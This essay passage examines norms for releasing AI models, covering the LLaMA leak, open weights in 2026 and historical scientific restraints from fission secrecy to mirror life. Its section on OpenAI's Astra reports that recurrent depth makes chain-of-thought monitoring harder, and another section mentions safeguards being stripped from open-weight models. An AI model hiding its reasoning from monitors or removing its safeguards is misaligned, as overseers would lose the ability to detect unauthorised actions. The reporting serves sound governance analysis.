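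Other people quoted by The Verge disagreed about the likely damage. The security researcher Jeffrey Ladish predicted a wave of personalised spam and phishing. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who are sceptical of claims about AI risk, wrote that there seemed to be no documented cases of malicious use of language models so far.

### What Meta did next

Three days after the leak, Reuters' *Meta will keep releasing AI tools despite leak claims* (2023) reported that the company would not change its release strategy. On 20 March, Meta filed a *Notice of Claimed Infringement* (2023) asking the code-sharing site GitHub to take down Presser's download program on copyright grounds. GitHub applied the notice to a network of 403 repositories, most of them copies of his. People could still use the BitTorrent version, which did not depend on GitHub. It was also legally uncertain whether copyright covers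 a list of learned numbers. *Runaway LLaMA* reported that users had put the models on Hugging Face too, and that Meta had filed takedown requests.

In June the leaders of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023), Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta's chief executive. They blamed Meta for the leak, which they called predictable, and hardly mentioned the leakers. They asked how many researchers had received the weights and whether Meta had considered offering access through an interface. Meta was a sensible target because it would have more models to release, whereas the senators couldn't identify the leaker or retrieve the files. The senators also noted that Stanford had quickly taken down its demonstration of Alpaca, a chatbot built from LLaMA, because of the chatbot's errors. But this had no effect on LLaMA itself, which thousands of people Meta had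 never approved could already run.

The following month Meta published the weights of Llama 2 under a licence that allowed most commercial use. Stella Biderman, EleutherAI's director, had told The Verge that failing to respect "good faith attempts to disseminate technology" would make it harder for people to release things. Meta instead became more open, but it already saw a commercial advantage in openness. The senators' letter mentions that Meta's chief AI scientist had called open models key to the company's success. A university laboratory without that advantage might well react to a leak as Biderman feared.

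### What hosts and suppliers of computing can stop

The unilateralist's curse applies to websites that host files as well as to researchers, because a harmful file stays available if even one site accepts it. A file can also spread without any site agreeing to store it, as the LLaMA leak showed.

If the most popular host refuses a model, that can still hinder the opportunistic attackers in Commey's analysis. Removing GPT-4chan from Hugging Face probably didn't stop anyone determined to run a hate campaign, but it may have stopped people who would have clicked a button out of curiosity or malice. Acting quickly is more effective because each early download can become another copy. Hugging Face had to design its gate during the controversy, and could have acted sooner if it had already had a rule.

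Suppliers of computing power have to refuse access even earlier, before anyone trains the model. Google could have prevented both replications of GPT-2 by refusing to supply the chips, but hardly anyone would need a sponsor to train a model of that class today. Fine-tuning an existing model, as Kilcher did, also costs far less than building one. Suppliers therefore have the most influence over the largest models, but most of those belong to companies with a lot of money and many possible suppliers.

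### Open weights in 2026

Individuals now also publish versions of open-weight models with the safeguards removed. The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* describes tests in which researchers could bypass the protections of all 21 models they tried.

A project's name can make it look like a release when it isn't one. After Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, an independent developer published OpenMythos, a guess at the model's architecture without the weights. It isn't a replication either, because a replication starts from a published description, trains a model and compares its results with the original's. Leahy's copy of GPT-2 failed even though he had the correct architecture, which OpenMythos's developer had to guess. OpenMythos gave nobody Mythos's ability to find software flaws, and it isn't evidence that Mythos is easy to rebuild.

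The Chinese company Moonshot made a much more consequential release. On 17 July 2026 it presented Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and said it would publish the weights by 27 July. In Moonshot's own tests, Kimi K3 generally did better than GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 but worse than Claude Fable 5. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* quotes Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, who responded by warning that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism". Moonshot published the weights in July anyway.

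Ball was in a poor position to shame Moonshot, because his employer sold access to competing models. He also had no shared norm to appeal to. James Landay, a Stanford computer scientist who had signed the letter against Kilcher, told Scientific American that open ecosystems win in the long run. American companies kept the weights of comparable models private, but they were protecting their products as well as the public, and Moonshot had not joined any agreement to do the same.

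Limited access to computing may even have encouraged the release. Moonshot had stopped accepting new subscribers three days after presenting K3 because it didn't have enough computing to serve them. US export controls limit the chips that Chinese developers can buy. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Scientific American that if a company publishes its weights, other firms can run the model on their own hardware and spread its influence. Chan didn't think the controls fully explained China's preference for open weights, but he said limited computing made the strategy more attractive.

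### OpenAI's Astra and a reported taboo

Companies can also break informal restraints on how they build a model. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported on 1 September 2026 that a technique OpenAI had used to improve its forthcoming model would also make less of the model's thinking visible.

Hashim (2026) explains in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that a model can do only a limited amount of computation in one step, so it tackles a hard problem by writing down intermediate results and reading them back. People can read this *chain of thought* too, and companies monitor it for signs that a model is doing something unauthorised. The new technique, *recurrent depth*, runs part of the network repeatedly within a step. This saves computing, but the model then does more of its work in numbers that people can't read.

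The newsletter Obsolete, whose author campaigns against the race to build such systems, argued that companies had largely avoided dangerous but tempting training methods, and that this one had been the most forbidden. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, the company seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines" in the industry. *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* (Kahn, 2026) reports that several specialists worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further. This is the precedent argument again, except that the practice at risk was restraint in training.

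OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, answered the next day. He and several colleagues said the company had limited its use of the technique to keep Astra's reasoning legible. Pachocki wrote that monitoring might well become harder, but for reasons that did not depend on such architectural changes. TNW (2026) quotes him as wanting to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". That fear was reasonable, because a rival that believes OpenAI has abandoned a restraint has more reason to abandon it too, even if the belief is false.

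OpenAI's own tests gave the critics some support. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company's documentation, which reports a "substantial decrease" from earlier models in how well people can monitor the model's chain of thought. This doesn't establish that recurrent depth was responsible, because GPT-6 Astra presumably differed from its predecessors in many ways. Pachocki could be right about the cause even though monitorability fell, as the critics said.

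It is also hard to say how firm the taboo had been. The clearest written evidence is a position paper from July 2025, in which about forty researchers called readable reasoning a new and fragile opportunity for safety. TNW points out that people on both sides of the Astra dispute had helped write it. But a position paper doesn't commit a company to anything, and there was no agreed limit on how much readability a developer may give up, so OpenAI could use some recurrent depth and still say it respected the principle. OpenAI began giving selected customers access to Astra within days of the first report. On 6 September, Pachocki's *An Alien Mind* (2026) called for stronger safeguards and international coordination.

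### Why pressure moves some people and not others

A threatened sanction deters somebody who is weighing costs and benefits if

p × s > b

where p is the chance of suffering the sanction, s is the loss it would cause and b is the gain from acting. The numbers below are invented, but they show how differently the same threat can work.

| Who is deciding | Gain, b | Loss if sanctioned, s | Chance of sanction, p | Expected loss, p × s |
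|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student using a real name | 2 | 10 | 80% | 8 |
| Anonymous stranger | 2 | 10 | 5% | 0.5 |
| Company | 500 | 50 | 80% | 40 |
| State | 500 | 5 | 80% | 4 |

Only the student has more to lose than to gain. The stranger would suffer just as much from a ruined reputation but doesn't expect anyone to find out who he is. Developers can change that expectation by making leaks traceable. Presser thought Meta could identify the leaker by matching the link in the leaked files to its records. If recipients know that a developer can trace a leak, p might rise to 50% and the expected loss to 5, enough to deter the stranger in the table.

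Tracing doesn't help when a company releases the model, because everyone already knows who did it. Companies care about their reputation, but a strong model can bring in customers and investment worth far more to them than colleagues' approval. Rivals who complain may also seem to be protecting their own sales. A state can ignore most foreign criticism, and the critics have little to withhold from it. Days after Moonshot presented Kimi K3, critics in America were objecting to a strategy that China's government openly favoured. President Xi Jinping had called for "open source, collaboration and sharing" at the 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai.

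Persuasion doesn't need a threat, so it can work where the inequality fails, but it does need a person who cares about the consequences and can make the decision. Leahy could change his mind in one conversation because the weights were his. Researchers inside a company may agree with its critics but not control what it builds. OpenAI's staff helped write the 2025 paper on readable reasoning, but the company still released a model whose reasoning was harder to monitor. When a 4chan user releases a model, nobody knows whom to contact.

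Governments can act against companies more easily than against individuals, because they can inspect, fine or license a firm with offices and customers. In 2023 US Senators Blumenthal and Hawley demanded an explanation from Meta, but their letter cited no law that forbade the company to share its model's weights.

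## How earlier scientific restraints held or broke

Long before Meta's LLaMA leaked, physicists and biologists had asked colleagues to hold back dangerous work, usually with no law to support them. Some of these restraints held for years and others failed within days, depending mostly on how many people could break them, whether others would notice in time, and how much researchers had to give up to comply.

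### Szilard's attempt to keep fission secret

In December 1938, chemists in Berlin discovered *fission*, in which a neutron splits the nucleus of a uranium atom and releases a lot of energy. If each split also frees enough neutrons to split more nuclei, the result is a *chain reaction*, which could drive a power station or a bomb.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, had been thinking about chain reactions since 1933. Weart (1976), in *Scientists with a secret*, reconstructed his efforts from letters and interviews. In 1935 Szilard proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries should show dangerous results only to one another. British physicists thought his chain reaction was unworkable, and they were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind. They also found secrecy alien to science, and because he had patented the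 idea, they suspected that he wanted money.

Szilard was unemployed and in New York when he heard about fission in January 1939. He took his worries to Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, who answered, "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that they both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the chance of a chain reaction, which he considered unlikely, while Szilard thought it meant assuming that one would work and taking precautions.

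On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot (later Joliot-Curie), who led a team in Paris. Szilard recalled in *The Intellectual Migration* that he had told Joliot nobody should publish if fission turned out to release neutrons. In the letter Weart describes, he was more tentative, suggesting that perhaps physicists should take steps to prevent publication and promising to cable if the Americans agreed on any. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot, mentioning his own fission research but not secrecy. No cable came, so the French assumed Szilard had given up, and in March they published evidence that fission does release neutrons.

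The Columbia physicists had independently found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. A few days later Szilard and Edward Teller argued for holding the papers back. Fermi disagreed but accepted the majority's wish and asked the journal to wait. When the French paper appeared, Fermi thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard replied that the crucial figure, the average number of neutrons per fission, was still unpublished. He expected Joliot to agree to withhold his results if the Americans stayed silent, because otherwise Joliot would be sharing his work without seeing theirs.

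On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a proposal to Paris. Physicists would still send papers to journals, which would record the date but delay printing, so nobody would lose credit for a discovery. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange results privately. Two prominent British physicists supported the plan. Niels Bohr joined too, although he doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts. A Washington laboratory promised to cooperate, and so did the editor of the *Physical Review*, who handled nearly every important American physics paper.

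Joliot refused in the first week of April. He believed in an international fellowship of scientists and disliked secrecy on principle. He and his colleagues thought that a bomb was many years away but nuclear power much closer, and that they might struggle to raise money for it if others published first. They strongly doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact, especially one promoted by two refugees rather than by Fermi or Bohr. They also expected private manuscripts to reach Germany and the Soviet Union. An American press release had wrongly reported that researchers in Washington had already observed the neutrons the French had found, so the Americans seemed to be leaking the secret.

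The US government's official account, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, explains Joliot's refusal much more simply, attributing it to the publication of a single letter. Smyth also lists Fermi among the physicists behind the effort to restrict publication, but Weart's evidence shows that Fermi opposed secrecy throughout and went along with it reluctantly. If Fermi had written to Joliot in support of the plan, the French would have had less reason to dismiss it as a private venture.

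Joliot's team relied partly on what replicators of AI models now call the substitute argument. The French believed that scientists everywhere were working on the question, but when they published in March, only the Columbia group was doing a similar experiment. Bostrom and colleagues add that Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, noticed the extra neutrons in 1939 and at first told nobody. Joliot could not have known about people like Rotblat, because someone who decides not to publish usually leaves no sign of it.

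On 22 April *Nature* printed the French team's estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and both countries then began official research programmes.

Weart thinks Szilard came very close to succeeding. That seems generous, since *Nuclear Fission* (1986), a study of how people reacted to the discovery, found it was common knowledge in 1939 that a bomb had become more feasible. Szilard's pact could have delayed the measurements, but it was too late to hide the idea of a bomb.

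### The secrecy of 1940

Scientists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission when war broke out in September 1939, but Americans kept publishing. A US government committee let the physicists decide whether to publish. Szilard withheld his own paper on reactor design in February 1940 and persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student, to withhold his doctoral thesis. Szilard recognised that this was a real sacrifice for a physicist without a reputation, and suggested a fund to compensate such people.

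Perhaps the most valuable secret was Fermi and Anderson's measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. The kind of reactor they had in mind needs a *moderator*, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the result, but George Pegram, a senior colleague at Columbia, sided with Szilard, and Fermi complied. German scientists later wrongly concluded that carbon absorbs too many neutrons. They turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, and never got enough of it.

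Withholding that number probably helped even though the principle of a reactor was widely known. Leahy faced a similar obstacle in 2019, when he had to guess OpenAI's unpublished training settings and his copy of GPT-2 failed. The Brown students soon got comparable settings from Grover's code, but the Germans had nobody to correct their error.

A restraint can also fail because someone doesn't realise that it applies to their work. In May 1940 Louis Turner of Princeton predicted that a reactor would produce a new fissionable element, later named plutonium, and at Szilard's request he delayed his paper. On 15 June two Berkeley researchers published the first step of the same process, having missed its connection with fission.

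The protests over their paper helped Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, who was already asking journal editors to send him any paper related to fission so that his committee could decide whether it was safe to print. A few other researchers could read the sensitive papers, and the committee expected to publish them eventually with their original dates. Within weeks the committee controlled what American physicists published on fission, with no government involvement.

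Breit succeeded where Szilard had failed partly because German troops were overrunning France. Ernest Lawrence, who led the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed such a procedure six months earlier. Breit also needed only a few editors to agree, while Szilard had needed every laboratory to comply.

In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that leading Western physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He inferred from their silence that they were probably working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to say so.

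### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, making *recombinant DNA*. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents, into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. A colleague phoned to object, and Berg postponed the experiment. By 1973 newer methods had made such work much easier, and biologists at a summer conference voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to examine the risks.

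Berg chaired the resulting committee. In July 1974 he and ten others published a letter in *Science* asking colleagues around the world to defer two kinds of experiment until an international meeting the following February. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. As far as anyone knows, no laboratory broke the moratorium.

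Researchers gave up little by complying, because the moratorium lasted seven months and did not affect most research. The signatories were also the people with the most to lose from it. They included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had developed the main technique, so the request was hard to dismiss as outsiders' alarm. Few laboratories had the necessary materials, and Cohen had asked researchers who wanted his *plasmid*, a ring of DNA used to carry genes into bacteria, to promise not to use it for hazardous combinations. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded much of the work, so defying the moratorium could have put a laboratory's grants at risk.

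About 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They replaced the moratorium with a scale of precautions, under which riskier experiments needed more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. They ruled out a few experiments altogether. *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) quotes the historian Luis Campos, who thinks people remember Asilomar too fondly and calls it "incredibly messy and human". Nobel laureates argued on both sides. According to Campos, the participants began drawing up guidelines only after lawyers mentioned liability.

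Participants at Asilomar mostly discussed technical questions and said little about the people the technology would affect. The organisers also set aside biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. In 1976 the NIH turned the meeting's conclusions into rules for the research it funded. That summer the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, which had no say at Asilomar, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months.

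The NIH began relaxing its rules in 1978, as evidence accumulated that the dangers were smaller than biologists had feared. In one test, researchers put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and found it far less infectious than the virus itself. By the early 1980s most recombinant DNA experiments needed only ordinary laboratory precautions. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to regret the moratorium.

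By the precedent argument's definition, Asilomar was mostly a false alarm. But it did not discredit caution among biologists, who still cite it as a model fifty years later. The graded rules probably helped, because they let researchers do most of their experiments while others tested the risks.

The 1974 moratorium faced little commercial pressure, but the NIH's rules soon did. In 1977 a laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco, which was racing to clone the gene for insulin, used a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified. The researchers said they destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved plasmid.

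### Bird flu, horsepox and edited embryos

In 2011 Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin separately altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. An American advisory board asked *Science* and *Nature* to remove the methods from the two papers. In January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such experiments, but it lasted about a year.

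The restraint on publication did not last as long. After the teams revised their papers, the advisory board reversed its position in March 2012, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper but by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. It had proposed giving the full methods to selected scientists, but nobody had a workable system for choosing them or for sharing the details legally across borders. Both papers appeared in full within three months.

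The pause was easier to keep because the field was small, everyone in it could see who had signed, and most of them depended on public funding. But it began after the experiments were finished, so the researchers had already produced the information that the board wanted to restrict.

No research pause applied when a team led by David Evans at the University of Alberta rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox that is not known to harm people. The researchers ordered fragments of its DNA by post and assembled them for about $100,000. They were working with a drug company and wanted to develop a safer smallpox vaccine. Evans told a World Health Organization committee about the synthesis in 2016, after it had succeeded. Critics feared that publishing the method would help someone recreate smallpox, which vaccination had eradicated by 1980. *PLOS ONE* published the paper in January 2018, after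 two other journals had turned it down.

Gregory Lewis, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, published *Horsepox synthesis: A case of the unilateralist's curse?* in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that February. He applied that theory to the synthesis and wanted scientists to give weight to their peers' judgement before acting alone.

The question mark in his title is reasonable, because showing that the curse was at work would require knowing how many other groups had considered the synthesis and rejected it as too dangerous, rather than as expensive or uninteresting. Evans could also reply that experts already knew the synthesis was possible, since other researchers had built poliovirus from its published sequence in 2002. The evidence is clearer for the journals. If one journal rejects a paper as too dangerous, the authors can try another, so the most permissive journal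 decides whether the paper is published. Breit avoided this problem by recruiting the editors together.

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, hoping to protect them from HIV. An international summit had declared in 2015 that such births would be irresponsible until researchers had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed. Many laboratories had the editing tools, and fertility clinics routinely transfer embryos. The summit's statement provided no way to find out who was planning such a birth.

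He Jiankui had confided in several American scientists, and some objected, but none raised the alarm publicly. Shlegeris could argue with Leahy in 2019 because Leahy had announced his plans, whereas He Jiankui's critics mostly learned of the experiment after the children were born. He Jiankui seems to have expected praise, but colleagues condemned him, his university dismissed him, and in 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. The punishment may have discouraged others from repeating the experiment, but it came too late to prevent the births.

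### Mirror life

Many biological molecules come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Known life mostly uses one form of each, with left-handed proteins and right-handed DNA. *Mirror life* would use the opposite forms throughout. Nobody has made it, but *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein and colleagues, November 2026) estimated that scientists might be able to in 10 to 30 years.

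Scientists first warned about mirror organisms in 1992, when a team made the first mirror-image protein, but few took the danger seriously. Ornes reports that in 2019 about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met to suggest ambitious projects to the US National Science Foundation, and mirror bacteria were a favourite. The foundation awarded $4 million for early work. John Glass, a synthetic biologist who was there, remembers that "everybody" thought the idea was cool, and says that no immunologist or infectious disease specialist attended.

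That year the charity Open Philanthropy began funding Kevin Esvelt's MIT laboratory to study biological risks, including mirror life. Esvelt grew worried and in 2022 took his concerns to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, hoping Relman would find a mistake. Neither Relman nor the specialists he consulted found one. By early 2024 a larger group was asking experts to disprove the claim that mirror cells would threaten human existence.

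Timothy Hand, an immunologist at the University of Pittsburgh, initially saw no problem with mirror bacteria, because the immune system can make antibodies against any shape. But other cells must first detect the invader, using receptors that are themselves left- or right-handed. Those receptors might not detect a mirror bacterium. Viruses and other predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not recognise it either.

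In December 2024, 38 scientists published *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), along with a 299-page technical report which concluded that nobody should build mirror bacteria. Several of them had worked towards mirror life themselves. Kate Adamala, the lead author, had shared the 2019 grant, and Glass said he felt ill when he realised where his own research could lead. Like Berg's committee, they were asking colleagues to give up something they had wanted to do. They also spoke up before anyone had the dangerous result, which the flu researchers had not done.

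The call has influenced funders more than it has changed formal rules. In *Danger in the mirror*, Ireland (2026) reports that several American funders have refused to pay for research aimed at creating mirror life. Participants at a 2025 conference marking Asilomar's fiftieth anniversary signed a statement that nobody should create it unless future research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. But Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity specialist at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, was disappointed that no major scientific body had imposed one by February 2026. He considered banning research that leads directly to mirror life an uncontroversial first step.

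Some scientists think the warning about mirror life exaggerates the danger. Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas, told Scientific American (*Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*) that mirror bacteria would be at a "gross competitive disadvantage" and would not survive well. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, pointed out in BBC Science Focus (*'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*) that short mirror-image protein fragments have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies. He also argued that several common antibiotics should still work, and that chemists could fairly easily make mirror versions of others.

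Computer simulations by Fady's centre, however, suggest that few existing antibiotics would work. Researchers can test much of this without building a mirror bacterium, by exposing immune cells to mirror molecules or trying antibiotics on mirror versions of their targets. The centre is offering grants for such experiments. If Perrin is right, the results could end the restraint, much as the virus tests of the late 1970s helped to relax the rules on recombinant DNA.

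The scientists also disagree about where to stop. Adamala would draw the line at a mirror version of the *ribosome*, the structure that assembles proteins in a cell, because she thinks the steps from there to a mirror organism would be fairly straightforward. Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, wants to develop mirror ribosomes because they could produce useful drugs more efficiently. He considers a living mirror organism far beyond present science and opposes a broad moratorium on early research. Ellington doubts that mirror life is a serious threat, but the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) records him as suggesting that a mirror ribosome might be a red line, so even people who disagree about the danger may be able to agree on a stopping point.

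Sebastian Oehm, who co-wrote the warning, told BBC Science Focus that the line should be drawn well before the final bad outcome, because otherwise even a small breach would be dangerous. An early line is safer but forbids some useful work. Oehm thinks the choice is easier here than with most technologies, because mirror bacteria are dangerous but not very useful, and the useful work on mirror molecules carries little danger.

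It is hard to tell whether anyone is defying the call. Ireland reports that the scientists who issued the warning believe nobody is now actively trying to make mirror bacteria. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) says that some laboratories have stated the goal of building a mirror cell. Both may be true, since a laboratory may have dropped its stated goal or not yet started work on it. Kalra and colleagues expect few reliable early warning signs. *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, November 2026) describes a possible way to detect mirror life, but detecting an organism after it has escaped would be too late to prevent its creation.

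Kalra and colleagues think scientists might still try to build mirror life if they reject the warnings, believe they can contain the organism, or want a weapon. They recommend that the United States work openly with China and promise not to build mirror life even if it suspects others of trying. They think secrecy isn't feasible because the materials and skills are available around the world. The geneticist George Church, who also helped write the warning, has said that a sufficiently mischievous person could already start from published work, according to Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*.

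The restraint will only be fully tested once laboratories can build a mirror organism. Suppose ten laboratories can, and each has a 0.5% chance per year of going ahead. The chance that all ten hold back for 20 years is 0.995 to the power of 200, or about 37%. A norm that almost everyone follows could therefore still fail, so it matters to keep the number of capable laboratories small by stopping research well short of an organism.

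### What AI release shares with these cases

The table compares these restraints with the one on full-size copies of GPT-2.

| Restraint | Who could break it | Could others object in time? | Main cost of complying | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission results, 1939 | A few laboratories | Yes | Credit and funding | Failed within days |
| American fission papers, 1940 | Many authors, but few journals | Yes, before printing | Delayed credit | Held |
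| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | A few laboratories | Probably | A seven-month delay to some work | Held |
| H5N1 papers, 2011–12 | Two teams and two journals | Yes | Delayed or incomplete publication | Failed within months |
| Edited embryos, 2015–18 | Many laboratories | Only a few confidants | The fame of being first | Broken |
| Mirror life, since 2024 | Probably nobody yet | Uncertain | Some useful research, depending on the line | Holding |
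| Copies of GPT-2, 2019 | More than five groups | For Leahy's, but not for the Brown students' | Attention and some research uses | Broken |

In 2019, not many more groups could have broken the restraint on GPT-2 than could have broken the restraints that held. The number may be similar for today's largest models, since few companies can afford to train them. But the number of groups is a poor guide by itself, because one group, Joliot's, was enough to defeat Szilard's plan.

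AI developers mostly lack a common funder. The NIH could make its rules a condition of grants, and researchers who wanted to clone genes had few other sources of money. Google came closest to the NIH's position in 2019, because it supplied the chips for both replications of GPT-2, but it wanted researchers to show what the chips could do. The largest developers now get their money from investors and customers, who generally want them to release products.

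Breit could stop a physics paper because its author needed a journal to print it, but an AI researcher can upload weights without anyone's approval.

AI differs from these earlier cases most in how quickly the work can be copied. A reader of the horsepox paper still needed months of skilled laboratory work to repeat the synthesis, and someone who read about fission in 1939 was years away from a bomb. Anyone who downloads published weights has the finished model within hours. A norm for AI therefore has to work before the first release, while restraint in biology can sometimes still work after a leak because few people can use the leaked method. Mirror life is the exception, since a mirror organism might copy itself and be even harder to recall than a file.

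AI researchers who withhold their work face delayed credit, as the physicists did. Weisskopf and Breit both offered to preserve the date of a discovery so that its author could withhold it without losing priority. A researcher who replicates a model and keeps it private has no established way to get similar recognition. In 2019 the Brown students became known for releasing their model, while the groups that kept their copies private remained mostly anonymous.

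Restraint in AI is also likely to mean giving up more. NTI's *Risky Business* finds no practical benefit in building mirror life, so scientists who hold back lose little apart from an interesting challenge. A powerful AI model can be useful to millions of people and worth billions to its developer. Fission had similar promise in 1939, when Joliot was thinking about power stations and the money he would need to build them.

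## How to build a norm before dangerous systems appear

American physicists agreed to hold back their fission papers in 1940, when German troops were already overrunning France. People who want AI researchers to respect one another's delays before a comparable emergency have to persuade them to follow a rule whose purpose is still partly hypothetical. Philosophers and economists have studied why people follow rules that no authority enforces, and their work suggests what this would take.

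### What makes people follow a norm

Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, argues that a social norm exists only in people's beliefs about one another. Unlike a chair, it would cease to exist if only one person were left. People follow a norm if they expect enough others to follow it (an *empirical expectation*) and believe that those others think they should follow it too (a *normative expectation*). Moral rules don't depend on these expectations. Someone can reasonably excuse not paying dues by saying that nobody else pays, but a soldier can't excuse murdering prisoners by saying that his comrades did the same.

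A researcher who thinks publishing a dangerous model is wrong in itself will withhold it whatever his colleagues do. A publication norm matters for everyone else, including people who would gladly wait to publish if they thought others would too.

In Bicchieri's account, a norm can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a game in which each player wants to do what the other does. A player who breaks the norm alone faces disapproval and other informal penalties, and may also have come to prefer following it. The table applies her rankings to two laboratories that have the same model.

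| Outcome for one laboratory | Without a norm | With a norm of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Both wait | Second best | Best |
| It releases and the other waits | Best | Third best |
| Both release | Third best | Second best |
| It waits and the other releases | Worst | Worst |

Without the norm, each laboratory does better by releasing its model, whatever the other does. With the norm, each does better by doing what it expects the other to do. The norm therefore makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it, because a laboratory that stops expecting the other to wait will release.

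Many norms survive some cheating. Public services keep running even though some people evade tax, because one evader hardly affects everyone else. A delay in releasing a particular model is more fragile, because a single upload ends it. But the habit of respecting delays can outlast a breach if most researchers still expect one another to wait next time. The Brown students ended the restraint on GPT-2, but this did not necessarily change what anyone would do about a later model.

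### Why private agreement is not enough

Many machine learning researchers were sympathetic to some restraint in 2019. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 524 people who had published at two leading conferences. They answered in September and October, after the Brown release but before OpenAI published the full GPT-2. Research institutions should review potentially harmful work before publication, according to 59% of respondents, although only 20% agreed strongly. Only 22% thought researchers must always share the trained model. The response rate was 17%, and opinions may have changed a lot since.

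Even if accurate, the figures would have given a replicator little reason to wait. Bicchieri reports that people's own views of what is right often don't predict what they do. Their behaviour more closely follows what they think their group believes and does.

Bicchieri and Xiao (2007), in *Do the right thing*, compared people's expectations about what others do with their expectations about what others think is right. They used a dictator game, in which one player divides some money and the other has no say, and led the dividers to expect either selfishness or fairness from others in the same role. When the two kinds of expectation conflicted, only expectations about what others did significantly predicted the dividers' choices.

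Kölle found a related gap in a public goods experiment, where people can pay into a fund that benefits the whole group. Participants thought it most appropriate to contribute everything but expected others to contribute only half. Their shared view of what was appropriate did not predict how people behaved on average.

A laboratory deciding whether to release a model has far more at stake than a player in either game, and it can talk to its rivals. Still, the experiments suggest that a survey or petition will achieve less than a few laboratories visibly delaying release.

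Suppose ten laboratories differ in how many others they must see waiting before they will wait too. One needs no example, another needs one, the next needs two, and so on up to nine. If they all act openly, the laboratory that needs no example waits first, the others follow in turn, and eventually all ten wait. Now suppose that the laboratory that needed one example needs two, and the rest are unchanged. Only the laboratory that needs no example waits. The result is the same with the original numbers if that laboratory waits without telling anyone.

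In 2019 OpenAI announced that more than five groups had replicated GPT-2, but didn't name them, so Leahy was almost the only person other researchers could see withholding a copy. Bicchieri writes that someone who helps start a norm may gain from being a pioneer. A field that wants early examples can make that gain more likely by publicly crediting people who wait to release their models.

### What the field has tried

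The Partnership on AI, a consortium of technology companies, academics and civil society groups, spent two years discussing publication with researchers. Some thought the consequences of their work were none of their business, while others felt responsible but had no idea what to do. Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) made six recommendations:

1. Researchers should report more about their work, including its likely consequences and the computing it used, which indicates how hard it would be to copy.
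2. They should make discussion of those consequences a normal part of research.
3. Research leaders should review possible harms early, when changing a project is still easy.
4. They should praise people who point out harms.
5. Conferences and journals should check that authors have thought seriously about consequences.
6. They should set up a separate review, with experts from several fields, for papers that may be too dangerous to publish in full.

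NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, had already tried some of this. In 2020 it required authors to submit a statement about the broader impact of their work, and it rejected four papers on ethical grounds after its advisers reviewed them. In 2021 it introduced a checklist that also covered research ethics and whether others could reproduce the results.

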